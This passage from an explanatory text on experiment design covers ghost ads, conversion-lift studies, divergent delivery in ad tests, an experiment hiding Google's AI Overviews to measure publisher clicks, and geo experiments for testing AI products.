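Ghost ads also record when each person would first have seen the ad, so the analyst can discard purchases made before that moment, which the ad cannot have caused. In an earlier experiment that used placebo ads, dropping the people who saw no ad and the early purchases improved precision as much as having 110% more users would have. Dropping the early purchases accounted for about a quarter of that gain.

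The method's drawback is the engineering it requires. Advertisers have no access to the auction, so the platform has to build the system. Any difference in how the system treats the two groups can bias the result. Johnson and colleagues had spent three years on Google's version and were still working on it.

### Predicted ghost ads

Part of the difficulty is that an ad platform often does not make the final decision about whether an ad appears. Google's display network proposes an ad to a website, which can refuse it because the price is too low, the advertiser is blocked, or the ad does not work in the visitor's browser. In the control group, the platform never offers the ad to the website, so it would record a ghost ad even where the website would have refused the real one. The ghost-ad group would then include people with no counterpart among those in the treatment group who saw the ad.

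Google's solution is to make a prediction for everyone. Before the platform looks up which group a person is in, it runs a simulated auction that includes the tested ad. If the ad wins, the platform records a predicted ghost ad, whether the person is in the treatment group or the control group. It then runs the real auction, leaving the tested ad out for control users. The analyst compares everyone in the treatment group who has a predicted ghost ad with everyone in the control group who has one. Some of the treated people will not have seen the ad after all, so the analyst divides by the share who did:

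effect of use = (average outcome, predicted and treated − average outcome, predicted and control) / share of predicted and treated who saw the ad

This correction is the dilution formula in reverse, applied to a group in which π is close to 1. In Google's first large test, π was 99.9%, so the correction hardly mattered. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ad, but those people saw an average of 1.5 ads, compared with 20.2 for the people it identified.

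Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing treated users who saw the ad with control users who were predicted to see it. If the simulation predicts 10% too many viewers, the analyst would be comparing 1,000 treated users with 1,100 control users, 100 of whom the real ad would not have reached. Simultaneous experiments can also cause errors. If Louboutin and IKEA are both running tests, IKEA may win the simulated auction for someone in IKEA's control group. IKEA's ad then drops out of the real auction, and Louboutin's may win it even though the simulation didn't predict a Louboutin ad. Google avoids this by running a separate simulated auction for each test.

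Even a perfect prediction matches the two groups only up to the first ad. Many platforms change what they show a person according to how that person responds, so someone who clicks on a shoe ad and visits the shop may see many more shoe ads. Nobody knows which control users would have clicked, so their ghost ads cannot increase in the same way. The first ad is still enough for a valid test, because the analyst can count everything that happens after it as a result. But an analyst who compared people with ten real ads to people with ten ghost ads would be comparing different kinds of people.

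### A test of retargeting

Retargeting means showing ads to people who have recently visited the advertiser's own site. Attribution reports overstate its effect because many of these people were about to buy anyway. The ads could also put people off by making it obvious that someone is tracking them. Johnson and colleagues tested retargeting with an online sports retailer in the winter of 2014. The ads targeted people who, within the past 30 days, had looked at a product or left one in a shopping cart or on a wish list. They showed people the products they had viewed.

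The researchers randomly assigned 70% of users to the treatment group and 30% to the control group for two weeks. Predicted ghost ads identified 396,793 treated users and 169,584 control users. The researchers first checked that the system had handled the two groups alike. Users' first predicted ads were on a similar mix of websites in both groups, and the groups had made similar purchases in the previous month. The table shows outcomes after each user's first predicted ad, with the control group's totals scaled up to the size of the treatment group.

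| Outcome | Control | Treatment | Lift | t, ghost ads | t, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | 364,228 | 426,984 | 17.2% | 13.3 | 5.1 |
| Number of purchases | 9,474 | 10,606 | 12.0% | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Value of purchases | $1,014,447 | $1,124,140 | 10.8% | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The 11% lift in purchases reported in the abstract refers to their value. The last two columns show the effect of dilution. A whole-group comparison of the same experiment was barely significant for the value of purchases, and would have needed about 17 times as many users to be as precise as the ghost-ad comparison.

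The ads cost $30,500, or about $27 for each of the 1,132 extra purchases. Those purchases brought in $109,693, so the ads paid for themselves within the two weeks only if the retailer kept more than about 28% of that revenue as profit before advertising costs. The 95% interval on the extra revenue runs from roughly $47,000 to $172,000, so the 28% threshold is also uncertain.

The true effect was probably somewhat larger. Google recognized people by cookies, small files in a web browser, so it missed purchases by anyone who saw an ad on one device and bought on another. The campaign was also already running when the test began, so some control users had seen the ads before, and the test measured the effect of two more weeks of ads.

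This result comes from one retailer, which had helped Google develop the system, and Google sells this kind of advertising. But the result is not out of line with others. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) found median lifts of 17% in visits and 8% in conversions across 432 experiments.

Ghost ads also let an advertiser show ads to fewer people without losing precision. Precision depends on the product of the two groups' shares, so the retailer could have shown the ads to 30% of users instead of 70% and measured the effect just as precisely, while cutting its ad spending by more than half. With placebo ads it would have saved nothing, because it would have had to buy placebos for the other 70%. A company testing an AI feature that is expensive to run or might do harm could likewise start with a small treatment group and a large control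 group.

### Conversion-lift studies

Google and Meta offer tests of this kind to advertisers as conversion-lift studies. A conversion is any action that the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a registration. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how Meta runs them:

1. As with its no-ads holdout, Meta assigns each user to a group by a calculation on the user's ID. This is a hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, and it also takes in a random number for each test, so different tests divide users independently.
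2. The auction runs in the same way for both groups. If the tested ad wins for a control user, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next best ad.
3. Meta lists everyone who entered the test, with the time at which they first did so, and adds the conversions that each person made after that time.
4. Meta compares conversions per person in the two groups, whether or not anyone saw an ad.

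Control users see the same things as in a ghost-ad test, but the analysis is by intention to treat, so people who entered the test but saw no ad still dilute the measured effect. Meta calls a result "highly conclusive" when it calculates a probability of more than 90% that the effect is above zero. This standard is lenient because, if the calculation starts with no presumption either way, about one in ten campaigns with no effect would meet it.

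To count purchases in the control group, the platform has to recognize buyers without relying on an ad. Advertisers on Meta place a piece of code called a pixel on their web pages, or have their apps report events. A pixel on the order confirmation page reports each purchase to Meta. Facebook users log in on every device, so Meta can often link a purchase on a laptop to the account of someone who saw the ad on a phone.

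Google asks advertisers to send customers' email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses in hashed form, and matches them with its own users. Advertisers' ordinary records often identify buyers by the ad they clicked, but Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* explains that such records are no use here because the control group had no ad to click. When Google cannot link a purchase to a person, for instance because of browser restrictions, it uses a statistical model to fill the gap, according to its *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data*.

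If incomplete matching affects both groups equally, it understates the number of extra purchases but not the percentage lift. Suppose a campaign raises purchases from 1,000 to 1,100 and the platform matches 60% of them. It would count 600 and 660, which is still a lift of 10%. If clicks on ads helped the platform match 70% of purchases in the treatment group, it would count 600 and 770 and report a lift of 28%. An AI company that withheld a chatbot from some customers would have the same problem if it learned about outcomes from conversations with the chatbot, since the control group would have no such conversations.

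Advertisers also have to decide how much advertising to withhold. Google notes that when a study covers only some of an advertiser's campaigns, control users may still see ads from the others. The study then measures the lift from adding the tested campaigns to the rest, which is usually smaller than the effect of all the advertising together.

### Divergent delivery

A/B tests between two real ads have the same problem as placebo tests. The platform randomly assigns each user to be eligible for ad A or ad B, but its software then selects a different mix of eligible users to see each ad. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery, a term they credit to Johnson's *Inferno* (2023).

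It can reverse the result of a test. Braun and Schwartz describe a landscaping firm that compares an ad about beautiful gardens with an ad about saving water. Suppose that 5% of nature lovers would answer the beauty ad and 4% the water ad, while among other people the figures are 2% and 1%. The beauty ad is better for everyone. But suppose the platform expects nature lovers to prefer the water ad, so that they make up 80% of the people who see it and only 20% of those who see the beauty ad. The overall response rates are then:

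beauty ad: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%

water ad: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

The firm would conclude that the water ad was better and might redesign its whole brand around it. Adding a holdout for each ad would not help. If nobody would have contacted the firm without an ad, these response rates are also the lifts. Each lift is correct for the people who saw that ad, but the ads reached different people.

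In Detroit, Braun and Schwartz could see only the gender of the people each ad reached. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a job in the domestic violence unit and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers. A gap of that size would seldom reverse a result on its own, but they suspected larger differences in traits that Facebook does not disclose.

Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had access to those traits and compared the groups in thousands of tests on 86 characteristics. Of these, 72 were numbers that Meta's software computes to summarize a user for ad targeting. If the groups differ only by chance, about 5% of the comparisons should be statistically significant. The researchers also counted how often a gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

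| Type of test | Number of tests | Significant differences | Gaps above 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion lift | 3,204 | 5% | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 25% | 22% |
| A/B, matched settings, seeking conversions | 8,173 | 32% | 14% |
| A/B, matched settings, seeking awareness | 612 | 18% | 5% |
| A/B, strictest settings | 3 | 5% | 0% |
| A/B, strictest settings, older tests | 17 | 5% | 3% |

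The lift tests passed, and the ordinary A/B tests clearly failed. The 22% figure probably exaggerates the failure, because the samples from some A/B tests had as few as 30 views per ad, and gaps above 0.2 are common by chance in samples that small. The 25% figure is better evidence, since significance tests allow for sample size. Large gaps were also more common in the 72 targeting numbers than in ordinary traits such as age and gender (24% against 14%), which supports Braun and Schwartz's suspicion.

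"Matched settings" means that both ads had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding rules. Divergence in these tests was smallest when the goal was awareness, because the software then shows the ad to as many people as it can instead of searching for those most likely to act. Gaps above 0.2 were more common when the goal was website traffic (29%) or engagement (28%) than when it was conversions. Divergence disappeared or nearly disappeared when advertisers seeking awareness also used single still images and showed the ad about once per person. Burtch and colleagues conclude that a careful experimenter can largely avoid the problem, while Braun and Schwartz consider it inseparable from targeted advertising. The more hopeful view rests on only twenty tests and one further case study, and outsiders can check for divergence only in age and gender. Even Burtch and colleagues advise against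 treating such a test as definitive.

They also argue that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful, because an advertiser that will keep using Meta's software wants to know how each ad performs with the audience the software finds for it. Braun and Schwartz accept that this suits some purposes, but according to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), they object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments. Their objection seems right, and Meta's A/B tests don't fully serve even the advertiser's purpose, because they count only the conversions that Meta attributes to an ad. An ad can therefore win by reaching people who would have bought anyway. Comparing all conversions among everyone eligible for A with all conversions among everyone eligible for B would be a fair test of the two ads together with their delivery.

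### AI products that adapt to their users

An AI product carries the same risk if it learns from its users whom to help or what to show them. Recommendation feeds work much like ad systems. Writing and coding assistants may learn when to offer a suggestion, tutoring programs may choose exercises based on a student's past answers, and some chatbots and companion apps remember earlier conversations.

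Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI tutor that decides when to give hints. Version A learns to give them mostly to struggling students, and version B mostly to strong ones. If the company compared the exam results of only the students who received hints, version B would look better even if its hints were useless. Comparing all the students assigned to each version would avoid this bias, but it would dilute the measured effect if few of them received hints. To measure what version A's hints add, the company could run version A's decision rule for every student, withhold the hints from a random group, and record when each hint would have appeared. This method, called counterfactual logging, can work for any feature that appears at an identifiable moment, including Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

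A model that never adapts avoids this kind of divergence, but who uses it and what they ask can still depend on the version they were assigned. If one version of a chatbot is better at mathematics, people with mathematical questions will use it more, so its average rating will come from a different mix of people and questions than the other version's. It is again safer to measure an outcome for everyone assigned to each version.

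When a product has a memory, the two groups in a holdout test are comparable only at the first encounter. Suppose a company withholds a chatbot's memory feature from a random group and records when the chatbot first uses a stored memory, or would have used one, for each person. It can fairly compare what happens to the two groups from that moment on. By the tenth such occasion, the people with the feature may have changed what they ask and how often they return, and some will have left. The company can therefore measure the total effect of introducing the memory, but it cannot isolate the effect of the tenth use by comparing the people in each group who reached it.

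## Recording where an AI feature would have appeared: the AI Overviews experiment

Google decides search by search whether to show an AI Overview, so a test can record when each one would appear. Google could run such a test on its own servers, but Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran one from outside the company using a browser extension, a small program that can read and alter web pages on the user's computer.

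### A test without Google's help

The researchers recruited US participants in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their last 20 days of browsing to exclude people who hardly used the computer. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the experiment. The researchers dropped 19 people because their work involved rating Google's search results.

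The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension changed nothing. For 374, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the other 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. The study tested removing the feature, so the usual labels are reversed, with the control group keeping the summaries and the main treatment group losing them.

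Google's system chose which searches got a summary before the extension acted, and in the same way for both groups. Outsiders don't know exactly how Google makes this choice, but the extension did not have to predict it. When a results page contained a summary, the extension recorded its presence and position, then left it in place or removed it. Each removed summary is equivalent to a ghost ad. Pages loaded in about two seconds in both groups, and more than 95% of people in each group said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were unsure.

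The method works only on desktop Chrome and can hide only what Google has already put on the page, and the researchers can no longer observe anyone who uninstalls the extension. It also depends partly on Google, which reviews extensions before listing them in Chrome's store.

### Clicks with and without summaries

The two main groups made 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered a summary. The table gives averages per search. Organic clicks are non-ad clicks to outside websites, including clicks on links inside a summary.

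| Outcome | Triggered, summary shown | Triggered, summary hidden | Not triggered, group with summaries | Not triggered, group without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on ads | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Clicks on other parts of Google | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Where a summary appeared, it cut organic clicks by 38% (0.23 / 0.61) and made searches without an organic click a third more common. In a revised draft from June 2026, Agarwal and Sen put the two effects at 39.8% and 34.5%. These changes from the earlier estimates are too small to alter any conclusion.

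The last two columns serve as a check because they cover pages the extension did not alter. The two groups should behave alike there, and none of the small differences between them is statistically significant. If the people without summaries already tended to click more, or if the extension had disrupted their browsing in general, the groups would have differed on these pages too. The researchers also swapped the two groups after the two weeks, and the effect reversed. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that only about 60% of participants still had the extension by then.

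The logging also removes noise. Across all searches, organic clicks were 0.52 with summaries and 0.64 without, a gap of 0.12. Searches that triggered a summary account for about 0.10 of that gap (0.42 × 0.23). The other 0.02 comes from searches where both groups saw the same pages, so it is probably chance. Summaries cut organic clicks by nearly 40% on the searches where they appeared, but by only about 15% across all searches (0.10 / 0.64).

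Without a randomly chosen group, an analyst can only compare searches that showed a summary with searches that did not. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) did this for a panel of 900 Americans, adjusting for the type of search, and found fewer clicks where summaries appeared. In Agarwal and Sen's data, even the unadjusted comparison is nearly right for organic clicks, showing a fall of 40% (from 0.63 to 0.38). It is badly wrong for ads. Ad clicks were more than half lower on searches with a summary (0.02 versus 0.05), but the group that saw no summaries had the same gap between searches that would have shown one and searches that would not. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, summaries came up on 53% of searches for information, which probably attract few ad clicks in any case, and only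 6% of searches by people looking to buy or do something.

### How much the null results rule out

Agarwal and Sen detected no change in how often people searched, but the estimate is imprecise. Over the two weeks, people with summaries averaged 98 searches and people without them averaged 5 fewer. The published standard error implies a 95% interval for this difference from 22 fewer to 12 more, so summaries could have increased searching by more than a quarter (from 76 searches to 98). Total clicks per person are more informative because they include any change in the number of searches. On searches that triggered a summary, people averaged 16 organic clicks with summaries and 7.6 more without them (95% interval 3.6 to 11.5 more).

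The two groups also gave Google almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, in a subtitle of *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), that the summaries "give users nothing". Radsch is an advocate for publishers' interests who discussed the paper on the experiment at a seminar. The survey asked about Google Search as a whole, after two weeks in which most searches had triggered no summary. Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten a slight gain in convenience by then. Neither the clicks nor the ratings measure how quickly people found an answer or whether it was right. The survey could detect a large change, though, since people in the AI Mode group gave ratings about a point lower.

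### Google's argument about click quality

Google had answered earlier reports of lost traffic. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, said that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" year over year and that their average quality had risen. Reid defines a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly go back. In April 2026 Reid argued again that summaries mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone grabs a fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* notes that Google has published no data to support this.

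In their revised draft, Agarwal and Sen tested the argument that summaries mostly remove bounces. If that is right, the extra clicks that people make without summaries should include many bounces. But about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds in both groups, and they found no significant difference in time on the site or returns to the results page.

A rough calculation shows how much this excludes. In the revised figures, 100 searches produce 37 organic clicks with a summary and 62 without. If 18% of the 37 are bounces, that is about 7. If all 25 extra clicks without a summary were bounces too, the bounce share would be 32 out of 62, or 52%, which the data clearly rule out. But if 28% of the extra clicks were bounces, the share would be only about 22%, and a test of this size could easily miss that increase. Sen also acknowledges that Google may define quality by something the extension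 cannot observe, such as later purchases.

Reid's claim about total clicks is compatible with the experiment. If people searched more for other reasons, total clicks could hold steady even though summaries kept them lower than they would otherwise have been. In December 2026 Google began showing website owners how many clicks its AI features send them. *Google has revealed its AI click data* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) points out that these reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

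### Why the AI Mode results are exploratory

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group with ordinary results and summaries. But many left the study or installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less, so comparing them with the other groups reintroduces selection bias. An intention-to-treat analysis would normally avoid this, but the researchers had no data on people who uninstalled the study's extension.

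AI Mode also replaces every results page, so no unaffected searches remain to serve as a check. The unit of measurement changes too, because someone in AI Mode may ask several questions in one conversation, and the researchers counted each conversation as a single search.

Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, summarizes a second experiment, which Wang and colleagues ran with 1,100 participants. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points across all of Agarwal and Sen's searches. Giving people only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points and made them more likely to use a rival search engine.

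### What two weeks of hidden summaries cannot show

The experiment hid summaries from a few hundred people and left the rest of the web unchanged, so it cannot show how publishers respond to years of lower traffic. They might publish less, charge readers, or sign licensing deals with Google, and any of these would change what everyone finds, including people in a holdout. Studies of whole websites, such as a comparison of Wikipedia's traffic across languages, come closer to answering that question.

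The 42% figure describes January and February, and users and Google will also change their behavior. People may learn to scroll past the summaries, which would reduce the effect, or Google may show them more often. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports tracking data in which the summaries appeared in five of 98 searches for brand names at the start of July 2026 and in most such searches by the end of September.

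The experiment also doesn't test the remedy British regulators have pursued, which is to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. When one publisher opts out, users may still see a summary drawn from other sites. For this reason, Agarwal and Sen expect opting out to recover little traffic, but testing that would require a group of users whose summaries leave out a particular publisher.

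### A procedure for other AI features

The procedure and examples below are extrapolated from ghost ads and this experiment. They do not come from reported trials, and their numbers are invented.

1. Define the trigger, the event that makes the feature act. It must depend only on things that happen before the user sees any output.
2. Run the same software for everyone and log each trigger before looking up which group the person is in.
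3. In the control group, withhold only the output. If the feature makes people wait two seconds, the control group should wait too, unless the delay is part of what the company wants to test.
4. Check that the triggers are balanced. With equal-sized groups, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of people in each who had at least one trigger. Then z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂) should usually lie between −2 and 2.

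If 4,000 people in one group and 4,300 in the other have a trigger, z is −3.3. Chance rarely produces a gap that large, so the company should look for a fault in the logging before reading any results. As with ghost ads, the analyst counts only each person's first trigger and compares everything that happens to the two groups from then on.

A company can also wait to assign people until they reach the trigger. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial in which *The Washington Post* did this to test AI answers above its own search results. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers when they first searched the site, so people who never searched could not dilute the result. But the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, so the analysis had to account for differences between readers who arrived at different times.

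Suppose an AI support assistant answers a customer's question when its confidence score passes a threshold (the trigger), and sends other questions to human staff. When a question from the control group passes the threshold, the software drafts and stores the answer but sends the question to staff. Say each group has 4,000 customers with a trigger, and 3,000 in the treatment group never contact the company again about the problem, compared with 2,800 in the control group. A usage report would show 3,000 problems solved by the assistant, but staff would have solved about 2,800 of them without it, so it added 200. The company should count repeat contacts by phone and email as well as chat, or it will miss people who gave up on the assistant.

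Questions below the threshold can serve as a check, as in the Google experiment, but a less reliable one. If the assistant frees staff to answer these questions faster, it also affects the customers who asked them.

Suppose a chatbot warns users when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, detects that they are describing an investment scam. To test the warning, the company runs the classifier for everyone but withholds the warning from the control group. Everything else in the chatbot's reply has to stay the same. If the chatbot also becomes more cautious when the classifier detects a scam, and the company withholds both the warning and the extra caution from the control group, it cannot tell which one helped.

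Suppose each group has two million users, of whom 2,000 have a trigger. Over the next two months, 60 of them lose money in the control group and 40 in the treatment group. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 40) = 10, so the t-statistic is about 2. If another 1,000 people in each group lose money without having a trigger, comparing all users would raise the standard error to about √(1,060 + 1,040) = 46 and lower the t-statistic to about 0.4. The log makes the effect visible, but only for scams that the classifier detects. It also leaves the company with a list of people it knew were at risk and did not warn, an ethical problem that a later section discusses.

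### Why an open-ended chatbot has no such trigger

People search Google whether or not it shows them a summary, so the search that triggers a summary occurs in both groups. A chatbot, by contrast, responds when someone decides to ask it something. People without the chatbot may instead ask a colleague, search the web or drop the matter, so no log can show when they would have asked it.

The company could treat opening the app as the trigger and turn away a random half of visitors. That might work for a single visit, but people who were turned away would soon stop opening the app or switch to a rival, so later triggers would no longer match between the two groups.

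It could also use records from before the test to predict who will use the chatbot, and compare only those people across the two groups. This is valid because the prediction cannot depend on the assignment, but the prediction will be far less accurate than Google's simulated ad auctions. Suppose 20% of all customers would use the chatbot, including half of the 30% the company ranks as most likely to use it. Comparing only that 30% raises the share of chatbot users in the comparison from 20% to 50%, but leaves out a quarter of all chatbot users. To measure the effect on all of them, the company has to compare everyone assigned to each group, even though the non-users dilute the measured effect.

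## Withholding from whole regions, schools or teams

Comparing everyone assigned to each group still gives the wrong answer if one person's access to a product changes another person's outcome. Random assignment does not stop members of the two groups from competing with each other or sharing what they have. The usual remedy for this interference is to assign people who affect one another as a unit, such as a whole region, school or team.

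### One applicant's gain, another's loss

Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 200 vacancies, and employers will fill every vacancy whatever happens. Each job seeker has a 20% chance of finding work. A job site then gives a random half of them an AI tool that writes application letters, and employers become twice as likely to hire a person with the tool as a person without it. Of those with the tool, 26.7% find work, compared with 13.3% without it. In a test that compares individuals, the tool would appear to double people's chances. But employers still hire only 200 people, and once everyone has the tool, each person's chance is back to 20%.

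A small holdout fails in the same way. If the site withheld the tool from 1% of job seekers, about 10% of that group would find work, compared with 20% of everyone else, and the site would again conclude that its tool doubled people's chances. The table shows what happens in towns where different shares of job seekers have the tool.

| Share with the tool | Find work, with the tool | Find work, without it | Gap within the town | Loss to those without it | Find work, everyone |
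|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20.0% | – | – | 20% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 16.0% | 16.0 points | 4.0 points | 20% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 points | 6.7 points | 20% |
| 75% | 22.9% | 11.4% | 11.4 points | 8.6 points | 20% |
| 100% | 20.0% | – | – | – | 20% |

When a tool harms people who don't have it, an analyst can't detect the harm by comparing people within one town, because the people harmed are the control group. The analyst has to compare them with people in a town where nobody has the tool.

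Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, built this comparison into an experiment on job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which individuals in each market would receive the offer.

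Let T be the average outcome of people offered help in markets where the share is s, C the average outcome of the others in those markets, and C₀ the average outcome in markets where nobody was offered help. Then:

T − C = the effect that an ordinary test would report

C − C₀ = the effect on people who were not offered help

s(T − C₀) + (1 − s)(C − C₀) = the average effect on everyone eligible

In the invented town with a share of 50%, the last line is 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × (−6.7) = 0.

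Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly from taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to eligible job seekers who got no help. This displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with each other, as one would expect if jobs were scarce. The researchers conclude that the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in one of those cities would have measured the early gain but not the harm to job seekers outside the programme.

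Interference can also shrink the measured effect, as it probably did in Twitter's holdout. If half the teachers in a school get an AI tool and pass its lesson plans to the other half, both groups may teach better and the gap between them may vanish.

The job site could offer its letter-writing tool to different shares of users in different towns. If it only wants to know the effect of giving the tool to everyone, it can use a simpler design that offers the tool to all users in some towns and none in others. The users who gain and those who lose are then in the same town, so the comparison between towns correctly shows no net gain. This design would not show who had gained and who had lost, which is the reason to include intermediate shares.

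### Running a geo experiment

Advertisers have long tested ads by withholding them from whole regions, as eBay did with its search ads. They often do this because they cannot connect an ad seen online with a purchase in a shop. The design also keeps most interference inside a region. *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, by Vaver and Koehler, and later papers from Google describe how to run these tests.

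1. Define the regions. The company must be able to give or withhold the product in each one and measure the outcome there. In the United States, advertisers use 210 regions that the research company Nielsen drew up from television viewing. France had no equivalent, so Google built 29 regions out of cities. Areas as small as postal codes rarely work, because people cross their borders all the time.
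2. Group similar regions. Vaver and Koehler rank regions by their sales before the test and divide the list into groups of neighbours. For a test that treats half the regions, each group is a pair.
3. Randomize within each group. Choosing one region from each pair keeps all the big cities from landing on one side by chance. It narrowed Vaver and Koehler's confidence intervals by about 10%.
4. Run a pretest period in which nothing differs between regions, usually for four to eight weeks. Then change the product in the treatment regions for a test period, usually three to five weeks.
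5. Return the treatment regions to normal and keep measuring for a cooldown period, to catch delayed effects.

The right cooldown length depends on the outcome being measured. In one of Vaver and Koehler's examples, extra clicks stopped as soon as the extra advertising did, but extra sales in shops continued for some time. In a test of an AI product, the cooldown would also act as a short removal study, showing whether any benefit or harm lasts after people lose access.

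To analyse the results, Vaver and Koehler fit this regression, with one observation for each region i:

yᵢ₁ = β₀ + β₁yᵢ₀ + β₂δᵢ + εᵢ

- yᵢ₁ is the region's total outcome, such as sales, during the test period, including any cooldown.
- yᵢ₀ is the same total for the pretest period.
- β₀ and β₁ describe how outcomes changed between the two periods for reasons that affect all regions, such as the season.
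- δᵢ is the change in advertising spend that the experiment caused in the region. It is zero in control regions.
- β₂ is the answer the advertiser wants, the extra sales for each extra dollar of advertising.
- εᵢ is whatever else made the region's outcome differ from the prediction.

The regression weights each region by 1/yᵢ₀ because totals vary more in large regions. Without these weights, a few big cities would dominate the result.

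If the advertiser spent nothing before the test, δᵢ is simply what it spent during the test. If it was already advertising, someone has to estimate what it would have spent anyway. Vaver and Koehler use the control regions to fit a second regression of test-period spend on pretest spend:

sᵢ₁ = γ₀ + γ₁sᵢ₀ + μᵢ

For a treatment region, δᵢ = sᵢ₁ − (γ₀ + γ₁sᵢ₀), which is its actual spend minus its predicted spend. The term μᵢ is the error in this regression.

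Kerman, Vaver and Koehler, in *Estimating causal effects using geo experiments*, report a test on 100 regions with a six-week pretest and a four-week test. The estimates were β₀ = 74, β₁ = 0.85 and β₂ = 3.1, so each extra dollar of advertising brought in $3.10 of sales, with an interval from about 2.8 to 3.4. Take a region with pretest sales of 10,000 and extra spend of 500, in the study's units. The model predicts test-period sales of

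74 + 0.85 × 10,000 + 3.1 × 500 = 10,124

of which 1,550 are due to the ads. The value of 0.85 does not mean that sales fell. The test period was shorter, and per week it corresponds to a rise of about 27% (0.85 × 6/4).

A company testing an AI product could replace advertising spend with an indicator that equals 1 in treatment regions and 0 elsewhere, which makes β₂ an intention-to-treat effect. Replacing δᵢ with the number of people who used the product would bring selection bias back in, because regions where many people adopt an AI assistant may also have more office workers or faster-growing firms.

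### When there are only a few regions

The regression above gets its precision from the number of regions, so it is of little use to a company that can test in only two or three. Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017), in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, offer an alternative that uses days or weeks as observations. It adds up outcomes across all treatment regions to get one daily series, yₜ, and across all control regions to get another, xₜ. During the pretest period, it estimates how the two move together:

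yₜ = α + βxₜ + εₜ

It then applies this relation to the control series during the test, which gives a prediction of what would have happened in the treatment regions without the change. The effect on each day is the actual outcome minus the prediction, and the total effect is the sum over all days:

φₜ = yₜ − (α + βxₜ)

total effect = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T

Suppose the pretest data give α = 20 and β = 0.5. On a test day with sales of 200 in the control regions, the prediction for the treatment regions is 120. If actual sales are 130, the effect that day is 10, and 28 such days would add up to 280.

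This works even with one treatment region and one control region, but only if the relation between them would have stayed the same without the test. A factory closure in one of the two cities would change that relation, and more days of data would not correct the error. Companies often pick such pairs by hand because their past sales look alike. Kerman and colleagues acknowledge that these matched tests lack the protection against hidden differences that randomizing many regions provides. Synthetic controls, which are also used when there are few regions, combine several untreated regions, weighted so that together they track the treated region's past. They improve the prediction but depend on the same assumption.

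An advertiser that wants repeated measurements can also rotate assignments, so that a region in the treatment group this month is in the control group next month. Vaver and Koehler (2012), in *Periodic Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments*, found that this gives narrower intervals than a series of separate tests. Rotation suits products whose effects fade quickly, but people who learned something from an AI tutor, or lost a skill because of one, would carry that effect into the month when they are supposed to be controls.

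### Why borders leak for online AI

A geo experiment assumes that people's outcomes depend only on what happens in their own region. That is roughly true for ads that send people to a local shop, though Vaver and Koehler note that ad systems sometimes get a person's location wrong and that people travel. It is much less true for AI products, because someone in a control region may use an AI assistant through an employer in a treatment region, or hide their location to get access. If 20% of people in control regions use the product this way, and 90% of people in treatment regions use it, the test measures only 70% of the effect of going from no use to full use. A later section covers this kind of contamination.

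What people make with AI can also reach regions where it is withheld. A programmer in one region writes code that runs everywhere, and a fraudster can write to victims in any region. Applicants for remote jobs compete across the country, so in the invented example, applicants using the job site's tool would take jobs from people in control towns, and comparing towns would again show a false gain.

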